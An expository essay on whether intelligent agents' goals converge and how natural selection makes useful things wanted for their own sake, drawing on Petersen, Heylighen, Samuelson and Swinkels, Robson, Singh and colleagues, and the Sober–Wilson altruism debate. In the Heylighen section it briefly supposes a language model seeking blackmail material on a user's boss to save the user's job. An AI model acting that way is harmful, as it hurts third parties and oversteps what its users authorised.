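Ends might also be constrained without being the same for every agent. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes an agent's goal as moving through the space of possible goals as the agent revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If objective morality compels every intelligent agent, the goal could settle at only one point. But it might instead settle at one of a few points, depending on where it started, or never settle.

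Agents' goals could converge for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the paperclip maximizer's code. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts its goal, and promises a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer agrees because doing so will result in more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that AIs in a highly competitive environment might all end up with nearly the same utility function, the one that works best for influencing others. As with promise-keeping, this depends on others being able to see at least part of what an agent wants.

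### Learning what one wants

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for convergence without assuming that there are moral truths with the power to motivate. He starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether a clip counts if it can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

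But it is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. To correct its goal, a machine would need some standard, and meeting that standard would then seem to be its real final goal. Without a standard, it would only be swapping one goal for another at random. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and, in *Machines learning values* (2020), still counts it among the problems in teaching machines our values.

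Petersen answers that people work out vague ends by making them fit with their beliefs and with one another. Scrooge, for example, comes to prefer good company to cash. Even if we describe this as finding a better way to get the happiness he always wanted, "happiness" is too vague a goal to have guided him, so he had to work out what he wanted. Coherence among his beliefs and desires could guide him in doing so without being a further goal.

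A coherent agent also has to make plans that its future selves will go along with. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman at war with herself, Hortense, who has the same indifference to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

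Petersen extends this cooperation beyond a single self. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a descendant, and a coherent machine will cooperate with any of them that carry on its goal. It will also see that its designers passed their goals on to it in the same way, so finding out what they wanted is part of finding out what it wants. It would realize that they wanted paperclips people could use. The designers' goals aren't sharply separate from other people's either, so the machine would look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

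These last steps look doubtful. Red and orange are different colours even though there is no sharp line between them, and a machine could likewise give its designers' goals far more weight than a stranger's. Petersen himself mentions that Allan Gibbard objected to a related argument by saying that a ruler like Caligula could coherently try to cause as much suffering as possible. He also concedes that his argument doesn't apply to a goal simple enough to write down in full, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape, size and alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

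Even if his argument worked, the machine would still get its ends from the creatures whose goals it considered. Machines built by another species would reason the same way and arrive at different ends, at least until the two groups met.

### Can an agent without values tell what matters?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that intelligence can't work separately from values, because an agent without values wouldn't know what to ignore. With about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, chess has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. A 500-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all, and real-world possibilities are unlimited. Researchers call the problem of deciding what to ignore the frame problem.

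According to Heylighen, evolution has given animals values that help them tell what is relevant, such as a dislike of bitter tastes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, instead learn from human writing which words are likely to come next, and they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. He therefore thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human bodies as raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

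We can test how much this shows by changing the goal of a chess program. A program that plays to win has too many possible games to check, so it scores positions and looks further into the promising ones. If it played losing chess, where the first player to run out of pieces wins, it would still need scores, but it should give high ones to positions where it can force its opponent to take its pieces. The program needs a way to tell good positions from bad ones in both games, but its goal determines which positions are good. Heylighen gives the example of bats that use echoes to find insects. A bat that lived on fruit would have little use for a sense that picked out insects.

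Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, which include preferences for means as well as for ends. A chess player may always prefer to control the centre of the board, but only because it helps her win. In Marklund and colleagues' notation, preferences like hers belong to V, the value of a state given what it leads to, not to r, the reward. With a good estimate of V, an agent can identify a promising next step without a long search, but agents with different rewards need different estimates. So the frame problem is a reason to expect intelligent agents to have many preferences about means, whatever their ends are.

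Heylighen makes a better case about what is easy or likely than about what is possible. Nobody knows how to write a sense of relevance for the whole world from scratch, and the ones we know of came from evolution or human writing and already included preferences. A highly intelligent sand-counter might then be very hard to build, and a model trained on human writing would be more likely to have human-like preferences than one whose goals were picked at random. To rule out the sand-counter altogether, he would have to show that no sense of relevance could serve its goal.

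His own examples suggest that a sense of relevance can serve very different ends. He says that developers have to train language models to refuse requests for blackmail notes or bomb-making instructions. He also worries that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. A model could do this only if its learned sense of relevance also worked for ends that most writers would condemn.

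Heylighen also argues that an agent obsessed with a single goal would never finish listing the obstacles to it, from termites to meteorites. But an obsessed agent can use rough rules like anyone else. Häggström's example of human single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose, presumably without first listing every possible obstacle.

Built-in values can save an agent a lot of thought. An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't first have to work out that the berry may be poisonous. A chemist could avoid the same poison without disliking bitterness, but she would need a test kit and time to use it.

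## When does selection make a useful thing wanted for its own sake?

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people want anything other than descendants. Selection favors reproductive success, so we might expect it to produce animals that want only that and treat everything else as a means. A clever enough animal could avoid poisonous berries without disliking their bitter taste, because it would understand that poison could stop it from leaving descendants.

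One explanation is that people want some useful things for their own sake because they don't know enough about the consequences of their actions. An agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would leave the most descendants if it wanted only descendants. But an agent that misjudges where its actions lead can leave more descendants if it also wants some of those actions for their own sake.

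### Whether to eat the fruit

Suppose a forager finds some fruit and has to decide whether to eat it. Her chance of living long enough to reproduce is p if she eats and q if she doesn't. Both chances vary from one occasion to the next, because a rival may be guarding the fruit, or a drought may make it dangerous to go without. She does best by eating whenever p is greater than q. If the chances never changed, selection could simply make her like the better action.

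The forager can't observe p and q directly. She gets a noisy signal about each and uses a single rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if one signal is reliable and the other is nearly worthless. Let δ be her estimate of p minus her estimate of q.

Success is worth 1 to her and failure is worth 0. Eating is worth a further y, whatever happens afterwards. So she eats if

y + δ > 0

If y is positive, eating is a terminal value for her. She would eat the fruit even if she became convinced that it made no difference to her survival (δ = 0).

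Samuelson and Swinkels assume that mutations produce foragers with different values of y, and that those with the best chance of success come to dominate the population. They don't simulate this process but look for the y that gives the highest chance of success, assuming that the true advantage of eating never falls, on average, as the forager's estimate of it rises. Their Proposition 1 is that the best y satisfies

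E[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

A forager with a liking of y is undecided when δ = −y. With the best y, the true advantage of eating, p − q, averages zero over the occasions when she is undecided, so she is undecided exactly where a perfect reasoner who knew her estimate would be. Therefore y = 0 is best only if E[ p − q | δ = 0 ] = 0, which means that when she estimates that the two chances are equal, they are equal on average.

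A slight increase in y changes her choice only when she was almost undecided. If eating is usually better in those cases, foragers who like fruit a little more will do better, and selection will keep increasing the liking until the advantage is gone. Small mutations are enough to produce this increase.

In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forager observes it exactly. The other chance, q, is always 1/3, but her signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to q. She takes both signals at face value. When they match, p is 1/2 on average, so eating is better by 1/6, although she thinks it makes no difference. If she has a liking of y, she is undecided when p is lower than the other signal by y. In those cases p lies between 0 and 1 − y and averages (1 − y)/2. This average equals q when y = 1/3, so 1/3 is the best liking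 for her to have.

The success rates here follow from Samuelson and Swinkels's numbers, though they don't calculate them. A forager with no liking for fruit succeeds 50.0% of the time. With the best liking, y = 1/3, she succeeds 52.5% of the time, and if she knew q she could succeed 55.6% of the time. The best liking makes up a little under half of the 5.6 percentage points she loses by not knowing q. The exact strength of the liking matters less, since any y between 0.2 and 0.5 comes within half a percentage point of the best result. Selection in a large population could still favour 1/3 over 0.2, but in a small one chance might easily decide between them.

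### Wanting as a correction

In this model, how much it is best for an agent to like an action depends on the error the agent makes about it, rather than on how much good the action does. An action can therefore be very valuable without the agent needing to like it at all. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, an animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship. People want sex for its own sake, which suggests to Samuelson and Swinkels that we are better at working out how to get sex than at calculating its benefits.

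The liking also doesn't correct the agent's average error. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 + 0.5δ when a forager estimates it at δ. If her estimates average 0.6, the true advantage averages only 0.4, so she overrates eating on average. But when she estimates an advantage of −0.2, the true advantage averages 0, so the best y is 0.2. Selection would make her more eager to eat despite her average error, because she underrates eating in the close cases where a liking can change her decision. An agent can even be right on average about both options and still benefit from disliking one of them.

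In general, if the true advantage is a + bδ, the best y is a/b. This grows as b shrinks, so the less informative an agent's estimates are, the stronger the liking should be. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, since we are unlikely to have good evidence that not blinking is wise.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection would change what the forager wants, rather than improve the forager's estimates, because wants are easier to adjust. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whatever strength of liking works best, however complicated the effects of carrots are. Giving people innate knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a fairly complete account of basic grammar, some of which we seem to be born with,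 would fill a couple of dozen pages, while even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

Improving the forager's single rule would not remove the need for likings either. If she faces many situations like the example, each with a different value of q, then under any one rule y = 0 is best for only one of those values. This argument depends on her using the same rule everywhere, because if selection could tune a separate rule for every situation, she could judge correctly each time and would need no liking for fruit. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that a single rule is unrealistic, but they think it equally obvious that people meet far more kinds of situations than they have rules for.

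The best liking for the same food can also change with the setting. Suppose the forager can either hunt for meat or eat a steak already in front of her. Going without gives her a 1/2 chance of success in both cases, and her signal about that chance is poor. Eating gives her a 9/16 chance on average in both cases, but the chance ranges from 1/8 to 1 for the hunt and only from 3/8 to 3/4 for the steak. She therefore learns more from a discouraging signal about the hunt than from one about the steak, and should be readier to act on it. The best liking is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak.

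If selection can't produce two separate likings for meat, it could produce the same effect with a liking of 1/8 and a displeasure of 1/4 at leaving meat that she can see and smell. She would then want to avoid looking at food she wasn't going to eat, although looking at it doesn't affect her chance of reproducing. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people put the cashews away before dinner, and why a dieter may avoid a steakhouse even if she is sure she would order the salad.

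### Too few children to learn from

Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an individual has too few offspring to learn by trial and error which actions lead to descendants. Food is easier to learn about, because a bird can try a source many times and see each result immediately. In an experiment Robson describes, birds called great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success and came within 5% of the best possible result.

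Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use two options to illustrate the problem. Option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and to one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. Someone who tries each option once and then keeps to the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tie, will settle on A only two times in three. Even after ten trials of each option, which would produce about 30 offspring, she would still choose B about one time in 15. Someone born with a preference for A would always choose correctly, and selection would favor that preference because those who preferred B would leave fewer descendants.

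People sometimes can't learn about a danger from experience until it is too late. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp full of poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per meal than the swamp is per crossing, but almost everyone who tries it will learn to avoid it. If people crossed the swamp every day for a year, about 31% would die, and the survivors would have noticed nothing wrong. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore expect selection to make us fear dangers that we might underestimate until they kill us. They also expect this fear to persist when someone tells us that a particular swamp has no snakes, as fear of snakes often does.

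Selection could also have produced fixed responses instead of wants. With 100 foods, an animal would need 4,950 fixed responses to cover every choice between two of them. If it instead liked each food to a certain degree and chose the one it liked more, it would need only 100 likings. Fixed responses also fail in new circumstances. Robson and Robalino describe an animal that has to decide which foods to look for and where. If the best places stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix both choices. If the places keep changing, the animal does better with a liking for the right mixture of foods and the freedom to find them for itself.

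Robson compares likings to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to positions. In Marklund and colleagues' notation, these scores are estimates of V. Selection may similarly make food's value as a means of leaving descendants part of r, the reward that the animal gets from food itself.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson proved a stronger result about an agent that has to learn which of several gambles is best. If the agent values each outcome by the expected number of offspring it produces, a simple rule of thumb leads it to the best choices, whatever the odds are. Conversely, an agent following any rule that always leads to the best choices must choose as though it had these values. This converse only covers the agent's choices, so it doesn't prove that selection gives every successful agent the same ends. Like Alice with her vegetables,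 an agent may choose as though it valued food without wanting food for its own sake.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson's account leaves out distinctions that other evolutionary theorists have drawn, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once we consider them. Robson's argument explains why learning from offspring would fail. It is less clear that flexible choice guided by built-in likings was the only workable alternative, since animals might combine a few likings with many specialized rules.

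### Old knowledge and local knowledge

Samuelson and Swinkels's forager misreads her signals, but *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) shows that an agent can benefit from extra ends even if it reasons perfectly from everything it has observed. Some facts, such as the value of fatty food, stay the same for many generations, so selection can adapt an animal's wants to them. Other facts, such as where the prey is today, are available only to the animal. The animal's choices have to combine both kinds of fact, but it has no way to look up the first kind.

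Rayo and Robson consider three ways to combine lasting facts about the world with an animal's own observations. The animal could be born knowing the lasting facts and want only offspring. It could be born with the right response to every possible observation. Or it could be born with wants that reflect the lasting facts and use its observations to satisfy them. They think only the third is realistic for humans, and they prove that under certain conditions it leads to the same choices as having all the information.

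For example, suppose a woman is deciding how many weeks of food to store for the winter. If she stores x weeks of food and the winter lasts σ weeks, her fitness is F = −(x − σ)², which falls if she stores too much or too little. Based on her ancestors' experience, the estimated length of the winter is s = 10 weeks. Based on local signs this autumn, it is t = 16 weeks. Let λ be the ancestral estimate's share of the total precision, where precision is one divided by the variance. The best amount to store is λs + (1 − λ)t. If the ancestral estimate is twice as precise as the local one, λ is 2/3 and she should store 12 weeks' worth.

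The woman has no access to her ancestors' experience, so if she cared only about fitness she would store 16 weeks of food. Rayo and Robson show that she will make the best choice if she instead maximizes

U = F − (λ / (1 − λ)) (x − s)²

Here the fraction is 2, so she minds departing from 10 weeks, more so the further she goes. This lowers her choice from 16 weeks to 12. She doesn't need to know why she feels this way. If the local signs were perfect, λ would be 0 and she would do best to care only about fitness. As the local signs become worthless, the extra term comes to determine her choice entirely. Wolves are presumably in this position and would gain nothing by wanting descendants.

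Rayo and Robson apply this to hikers on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers. A single bear is more dangerous than a single river, but rivers are so common that they are the greater danger overall. People seldom have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so a strong built-in fear rarely leads them astray. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and can usually judge the crossing on the spot better than a built-in fear could.

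Built-in fears may still need experience to bring them out. According to research that Rayo and Robson cite, monkeys aren't born afraid of snakes, but they quickly learn to fear them after seeing another monkey do so. Researchers find it much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way. Selection may therefore have settled how readily monkeys learn to fear particular things, rather than the fear itself.

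### Searching for the best rewards

Computer simulations make it possible to compare thousands of sets of ends. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two measures that people often confuse. Fitness was the score by which the researchers judged an agent's whole life, and reward was the signal from which the agent learned during that life. The best reward function r\* is the one whose learners have the highest average fitness:

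r\* = argmaxᵣ E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function r in a randomly chosen world, F(h) is its fitness, and "argmax" means the r that maximizes average fitness. One candidate rewards fitness alone, so the best reward function must do at least as well as that one. The interesting questions are how much better it does and what else it rewards.

In their first experiment, agents lived in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. They gained fitness for every step on which they were not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that did better than rewarding food alone also penalized hungry agents for being thirsty. Unlike in the world with the fruit, the strength of this extra want had to be about right. The best penalty for thirst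 was 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did well. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues also describe a second experiment, with boxes. The grid was the same size, and the agent had to go through gaps in the walls to get around. Two boxes stood in randomly chosen corners and stayed there for the agent's whole life. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box had a 1 in 10 chance of closing on each step. Fitness was the amount of food eaten.

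The agents used Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was closed, open or just opening. In one version, the agents lived for 10,000 steps and could always find food in closed boxes. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half.

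The best reward functions in both versions favoured opening boxes as well as eating. In the version with empty boxes, a hungry agent got −0.01 when a box was just opening and −0.05 otherwise. The 0.04 difference favours opening boxes even though both rewards are negative, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. In the version with food throughout, opening a box earned a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2, while its other rewards were slightly below zero.

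Agents with the best reward function did better than those rewarded only for eating. They ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while the others mostly waited by one box for it to close. When food came late, the agents that had been opening boxes already knew the way to both and started eating at once. Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't always take the time to eat.

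The first half of the long lives is much like the miser's currency collapse, because the agents kept opening boxes for 10,000 steps even though it brought no food. Opening boxes was an end for them, at least in the sense that its reward didn't depend on any prediction of food. But the researchers had decided in advance what a reward could depend on, so the search could not have made the agents want anything else. They also tried the candidates one after another rather than simulating an evolving population.

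In another experiment, the agent looked for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. It could see a worm only from the same square, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned its moves using what it had learned about the grid, but it treated its present surroundings as all it needed to know and didn't remember which corridors it had just checked. It expected to find worms where it had found them before. When the only reward was for eating, it got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random.

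The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the agent had not done recently in the same place. With these rewards, the agent ate 408.7 worms on average. It still expected worms in the wrong places, but it soon moved on. An agent that could remember where it had looked would presumably have needed less of this curiosity.

In these experiments, selection built some things into the rewards and left others to learning, in line with Rayo and Robson's division. Boxes held food in every world, and the best rewards favoured opening them. The boxes were in different corners in each world, so each agent had to learn where they were. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between rewards for things like eating and those for things like play. Even sex only makes descendants more likely, and childhood play does so less directly.

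Elfwing and colleagues used a method modelled on evolution to find shaping rewards, which help an agent learn without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. Adding such rewards is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates of how much reward its actions will bring, and experience eventually replaces those estimates. An agent that started with a high estimate for opening boxes might have stopped opening them during 10,000 steps without food. The lasting reward for opening boxes was useful because experience could not remove it.

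### The same task, different ends

If wants compensate for what agents don't know or can't learn, agents facing the same task should need different ends when their knowledge differs. We can check this with the fruit example in the table below, where p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, q is 1/3, and only the forager's information changes. Samuelson and Swinkels give the best liking for the third forager, and the other figures follow from their model by simple arithmetic.

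| What the forager goes by | Best liking for eating | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Sees p and knows that q is 1/3 | 0 | 55.6% |
| Sees p and always believes that q is 1/2 | 1/6 | 55.6% |
| Sees p and has a random signal about q | 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Has random signals about both | 1 or more | 50.0% |

The fourth forager has no useful information, and p is higher than q on average, so she should always eat. A liking of 1 or more ensures that she does. The first forager faces the same task but should not like eating at all. Samuelson and Swinkels have a similar example in which q is 1/6. As the forager's information about p improves from useless to perfect, the best liking falls from at least 1 to 2/3.

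But better information doesn't always mean weaker likings. In another of their examples, the agent has better information in one situation than in another, but needs a dislike only in the first, because that is where it makes a systematic mistake when undecided.

Agents with different gaps in their knowledge can also need the same ends. A forager who believes every difference between p and q is twice its real size will almost always be wrong about that size. But she is right about which chance is larger, so her best y is 0, the same as for someone who knows everything. The implication that the same task produces the same ends only in agents with similar gaps is therefore slightly too strong. Only their error when they are undecided has to match.

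Limits on learning have the same effect as gaps in knowledge. Singh and colleagues point out that if the agents in the boxes experiment had lived long enough in an unchanging world, a reward for food alone would have led them to the best behaviour. This follows from a theorem about Q-learning, but the researchers didn't test it with longer lives. Short-lived and very long-lived agents could therefore need different rewards to do well with the same boxes. Very long-lived agents could still keep the reward for opening boxes if it did them little harm.

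Agents that face the same task under the same limits may still end up wanting different things. In a simplified version of Rayo and Robson's model, with a finite number of possible situations, many different utility functions can lead to the same best choices if there are more situations than signals to tell them apart. Selection can't favor one of these functions over another, so which one a species ends up with could depend on which mutations happened to come first. Rayo and Robson also suggest that humans may have wants of this kind instead of inborn knowledge by historical accident, if both would have led to the same choices.

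The first two foragers in the table show how hard such differences can be to see. One knows that q is 1/3 and doesn't care about eating for its own sake. The other thinks q is 1/2 and has a liking of 1/6. Both eat whenever p is above 1/3, so they make the same choices and are equally successful. If the second forager learns the true value of q, she will still like eating, so she will eat whenever p is above 1/6, and her chance of success will drop from 55.6% to 54.2%.

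## Could selection have done the same work with an instrumental desire?

Two foragers who want different things can make the same choices and leave the same number of descendants, in which case natural selection favours neither. So we may not be able to tell from a behaviour's usefulness which desire produces it. A mother may feed and protect her child because she wants the child to do well for the child's own sake, or only because she wants to avoid the misery she would feel if the child did badly. If both desires lead to the same care, selection could have produced either.

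The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selection probably gave parents an ultimate concern for their children, because an instrumental desire depends on a belief and so can fail too easily. They called their case provisional. Stich answers that selection could have protected that belief instead.

### Three ways to make a parent care

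Sober and Wilson chose parental care because selection almost certainly shaped it. Parents who neglect their children risk having no grandchildren, so the example avoids the dispute about whether selection can favour organisms that sacrifice their own fitness.

Sober and Wilson compare three designs. An altruistic parent cares about her child's welfare as an end. A hedonistic parent cares only about her own pleasure and pain, but feels good when her child does well and bad when the child does badly. A pluralistic parent has both motives. They argue against hedonism in particular because they consider it the hardest form of egoism to refute.

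Which design evolved could depend on availability, energetic efficiency and reliability. Availability matters because selection can spread a trait only if some ancestors already had it, and efficiency matters because building and running a mental mechanism uses resources. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that altruism was less available than hedonism or used more energy, so they base their argument on reliability, meaning how dependably each design gets parents to help.

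Stich describes two versions of the hedonist's reasoning, in more detail than they did. In what he calls Future Pain Hedonism, a mother believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't do what is most helpful for her child. In Current Pain Hedonism, her child's need makes her feel bad now. She notices the feeling, knows its cause and believes helping will end it. In either version, she then works out what would help, such as feeding a crying baby, just as an altruist would.

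### Pain at the right time and in the right amount

Current Pain Hedonism works only if a mother feels bad when she believes that her child is in trouble. Sober and Wilson think this link very likely fails sometimes. She would then notice the problem and feel nothing, whereas an altruist would act on the belief directly.

Stich agrees that the link would sometimes fail, but points out that selection has produced such links elsewhere. When people believe they are in danger, they become afraid, and the fear gets them to protect themselves. Selection could in principle have produced, without fear, an ultimate desire to take protective action whenever they believed they were in danger. It produced fear anyway, so Sober and Wilson would need a further argument to show that it didn't produce a similar link in parents.

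The comparison with fear answers their objection but gives hedonism little support. A frightened person may want to get away from the tiger without wanting this as a means of ending the fear. Similarly, distress about a child could produce an ultimate desire to help. So an altruistic design could also depend on feelings and fail when those feelings fail.

The hedonist's feelings must also be strong enough. Sober and Wilson say that the pleasure of seeing one's children do well has to exceed the pleasure of chocolate ice cream or a temple massage, which may take "tricky engineering". Stich replies that fear needs the same adjustment, because a tiger on the path must frighten you much more than the thought of stubbing your toe as you run. He also reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that altruists have many other ultimate desires, so selection would have to make their concern for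 their children outweigh most of those.

Sober and Wilson also argue that a pluralistic parent would be more reliable than a hedonistic one because she has two motives to help. If each motive worked on 90% of occasions and they failed independently, she would help on 99%. But both motives depend on her believing the child needs help, so a mother who sleeps through the crying will act on neither. Stich's own objection is that backups have drawbacks. People have only one heart and one liver, although losing either is fatal, and engineers also build crucial systems without backups. We would need to know the drawbacks and benefits of a second motive before concluding that selection would favour it.

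### Losing the belief

Sober and Wilson's last argument is about learning. Suppose a hedonistic mother comforts her baby to feel better, but doesn't feel better. If she learns from experience, she will probably be less inclined to comfort the baby next time. Sober and Wilson say her desire to help will last only if she is "trapped by an unalterable illusion". An altruistic mother might also be disappointed, but she would still have her reason to help.

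Stich objects that the mother can't tell from the failure which of her beliefs was wrong. If she fed the baby and it kept crying, she may decide that it was tired rather than hungry. She can then keep believing that she will feel better once she does what the baby needs.

Stich still considers the argument powerful and original. Both versions of hedonism depend on the parent's belief about how helping affects her own feelings, and she could lose that belief through good evidence, misleading evidence, or a theory that contradicts it. For example, a guru might persuade her that parents who ignore their children's troubles feel serene.

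Losing this belief would do much more damage than an occasional failure to feel distress. A mother whose distress failed to appear on one occasion in 100 would still help on the other 99. But if each mother had a 1% chance per year of losing the belief for good, about one in six would stop caring for her child within 18 years. Selection would strongly favour anything that prevented this, and an ultimate desire to help would prevent it because it doesn't depend on the belief.

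### Protecting the belief

Selection could also prevent the loss by making the belief very hard to change. Stich suggests that a mother's assumption that she will feel bad if she neglects her child might be a "sticky" belief-like state, as resistant to evidence as the rules of grammar that speakers follow. She would then keep wanting to help her child whatever she learned about her feelings, and her desire would be as secure as an altruist's.

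Only the link would be closed to evidence. The desire it produced could still combine with ordinary beliefs, so a mother could learn from a doctor how to treat a fever. The link wouldn't have to be true, since some belief-like states that aren't strictly true increase fitness. Selection may have produced the unalterable illusion that Sober and Wilson describe. Stich claims only that the argument from reliability can't rule this out, not that parents actually work this way.

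In the future-pain version, selection might not need to make a mother miserable when she neglects her child. If she had a fixed assumption that neglect leads to misery, she would keep expecting misery even after neglecting her child several times and feeling fine. The misery she expected would still have to seem bad enough to outweigh the ice cream.

Stich's suggestion requires only one assumption, so it is barely weakened by Samuelson and Swinkels's point that selection can adjust wants more easily than it can supply knowledge.

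In the current-pain version, protecting a mother's belief that helping her child would stop her feeling bad doesn't ensure that she helps. If she discovers that a strong drink also works and is quicker, she can keep the belief and still choose the drink. To prevent this, selection would have to protect a belief that rules out other remedies, such as the future-pain belief that she will feel bad *unless* she helps.

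Even protecting the assumption from revision might not be enough. A mother could come to believe, on good evidence, that the drink would leave her feeling fine, while the protected assumption still implied that it would not. People's innate assumptions about physical objects are just as stubborn, but someone who has learned better physics can still act on it. Selection would therefore have to make the assumption permanent and also make it override contrary beliefs when a mother was deciding what to do. An ultimate desire to help needs neither, which seems a modest point in its favour.

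### Is weak evidence still evidence?

Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011). He argues that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to establish everything Stich concludes. He still finds the evolutionary case compelling.

Stich does conclude too much when he says that their analysis provides no evidence for psychological altruism, because evidence against one rival is some evidence for the designs that remain. Suppose three designs start out equally likely: an altruist, a hedonist with an ordinary belief and a hedonist with a protected one. If selection was ten times less likely to produce the hedonist with the ordinary belief than either of the others, because she would be so unreliable, the probability of altruism rises from 33% to about 48%.

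But the probability of the hedonist with a protected belief also rises to about 48%. If the two designs produce the same behaviour equally reliably, selection for reliability can't make one more likely than the other. Such selection gives us reason to expect a desire that new beliefs can't remove, but no reason to think that desire is terminal rather than instrumental. To decide that, we would need to know something else, such as which design appeared first or which takes less effort to run.

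Evolution could shape egoistic minds to behave as altruistic ones would. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, Schulz (2013) tries to resolve the resulting impasse. One possible approach is to compare how much thinking each kind of mind has to do.

### When does it pay to want to help?

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, point out that when an animal should help another depends on how closely the two are related, how likely the recipient is to return the favour, and whether the group rewards helpers or punishes those who don't help. An animal usually can't find out all of this and combine it correctly, so it needs a rule that works well enough most of the time.

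Some animals help others without any desire to do so. Many social insects help each other automatically, and a cow's milk flows by reflex. Piccinini and Schulz count something as a desire only if it represents a goal, though it can be as simple as an urge to soothe a crying baby. They think automatic mechanisms evolved before desires, so neither egoism nor altruism should be the default explanation when an animal helps another.

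An egoist who works out each time whether helping will benefit her is the most flexible kind of helper. This can work well when the other party will have to repay her, but with a stranger, she often can't know whether a reward will come. An egoist may also help her relatives too little. Selection can favour helping a sister even at some cost to the helper's own reproduction, because sisters share many genes. An egoist whose sense of her own well-being follows her own reproductive success would not help in such cases.

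Piccinini and Schulz therefore expect selection to favour an innate disposition to form ultimate desires to help when the need is easy to recognize and helping demands little of the helper but has large benefits. The right kind of help must also vary too much for a reflex. Their main example is needy offspring. A parent can recognize a child in need fairly easily, but hunger, cold and a fall from a tree call for different responses, so the parent benefits from having a goal and reasoning about how to reach it. They expect similar desires to help needy partners and perhaps injured group members.

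In other situations, whether helping benefits the helper may vary from one generation to the next but stay much the same during one animal's life. An inborn desire would then often be wrong, and working out the benefits every time would be too difficult. Piccinini and Schulz think that animals in this position do best by learning whom to want to help. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats depend on cooperation, but members of their groups can take shared resources without contributing. A wolf that found it rewarding to help good partners could come to want to help them without also coming to want to help freeloaders.

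The capacity to learn from rewards probably evolved because it benefits the learner, and even sea slugs have it. Piccinini and Schulz argue that this doesn't make the desires it produces selfish, because what a desire is about is separate from why the mechanism that produces it evolved. A wolf could want its packmate to do well for the packmate's own sake, even if the ability to acquire such desires evolved entirely because it helped wolves like itself reproduce.

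One could object that the wolf wants the reward and helps only to get it. Piccinini and Schulz discuss a similar objection to altruism that comes from empathy, which is that it is selfish because helping makes the helper feel better. They answer that the good feeling may be a by-product of the helper getting what she wanted, not her reason for acting. That is possible, but an animal could also learn to help for the sake of the feeling. It would learn from the same rewards as an animal for which the feeling is only a by-product, and the two might help on the same occasions.

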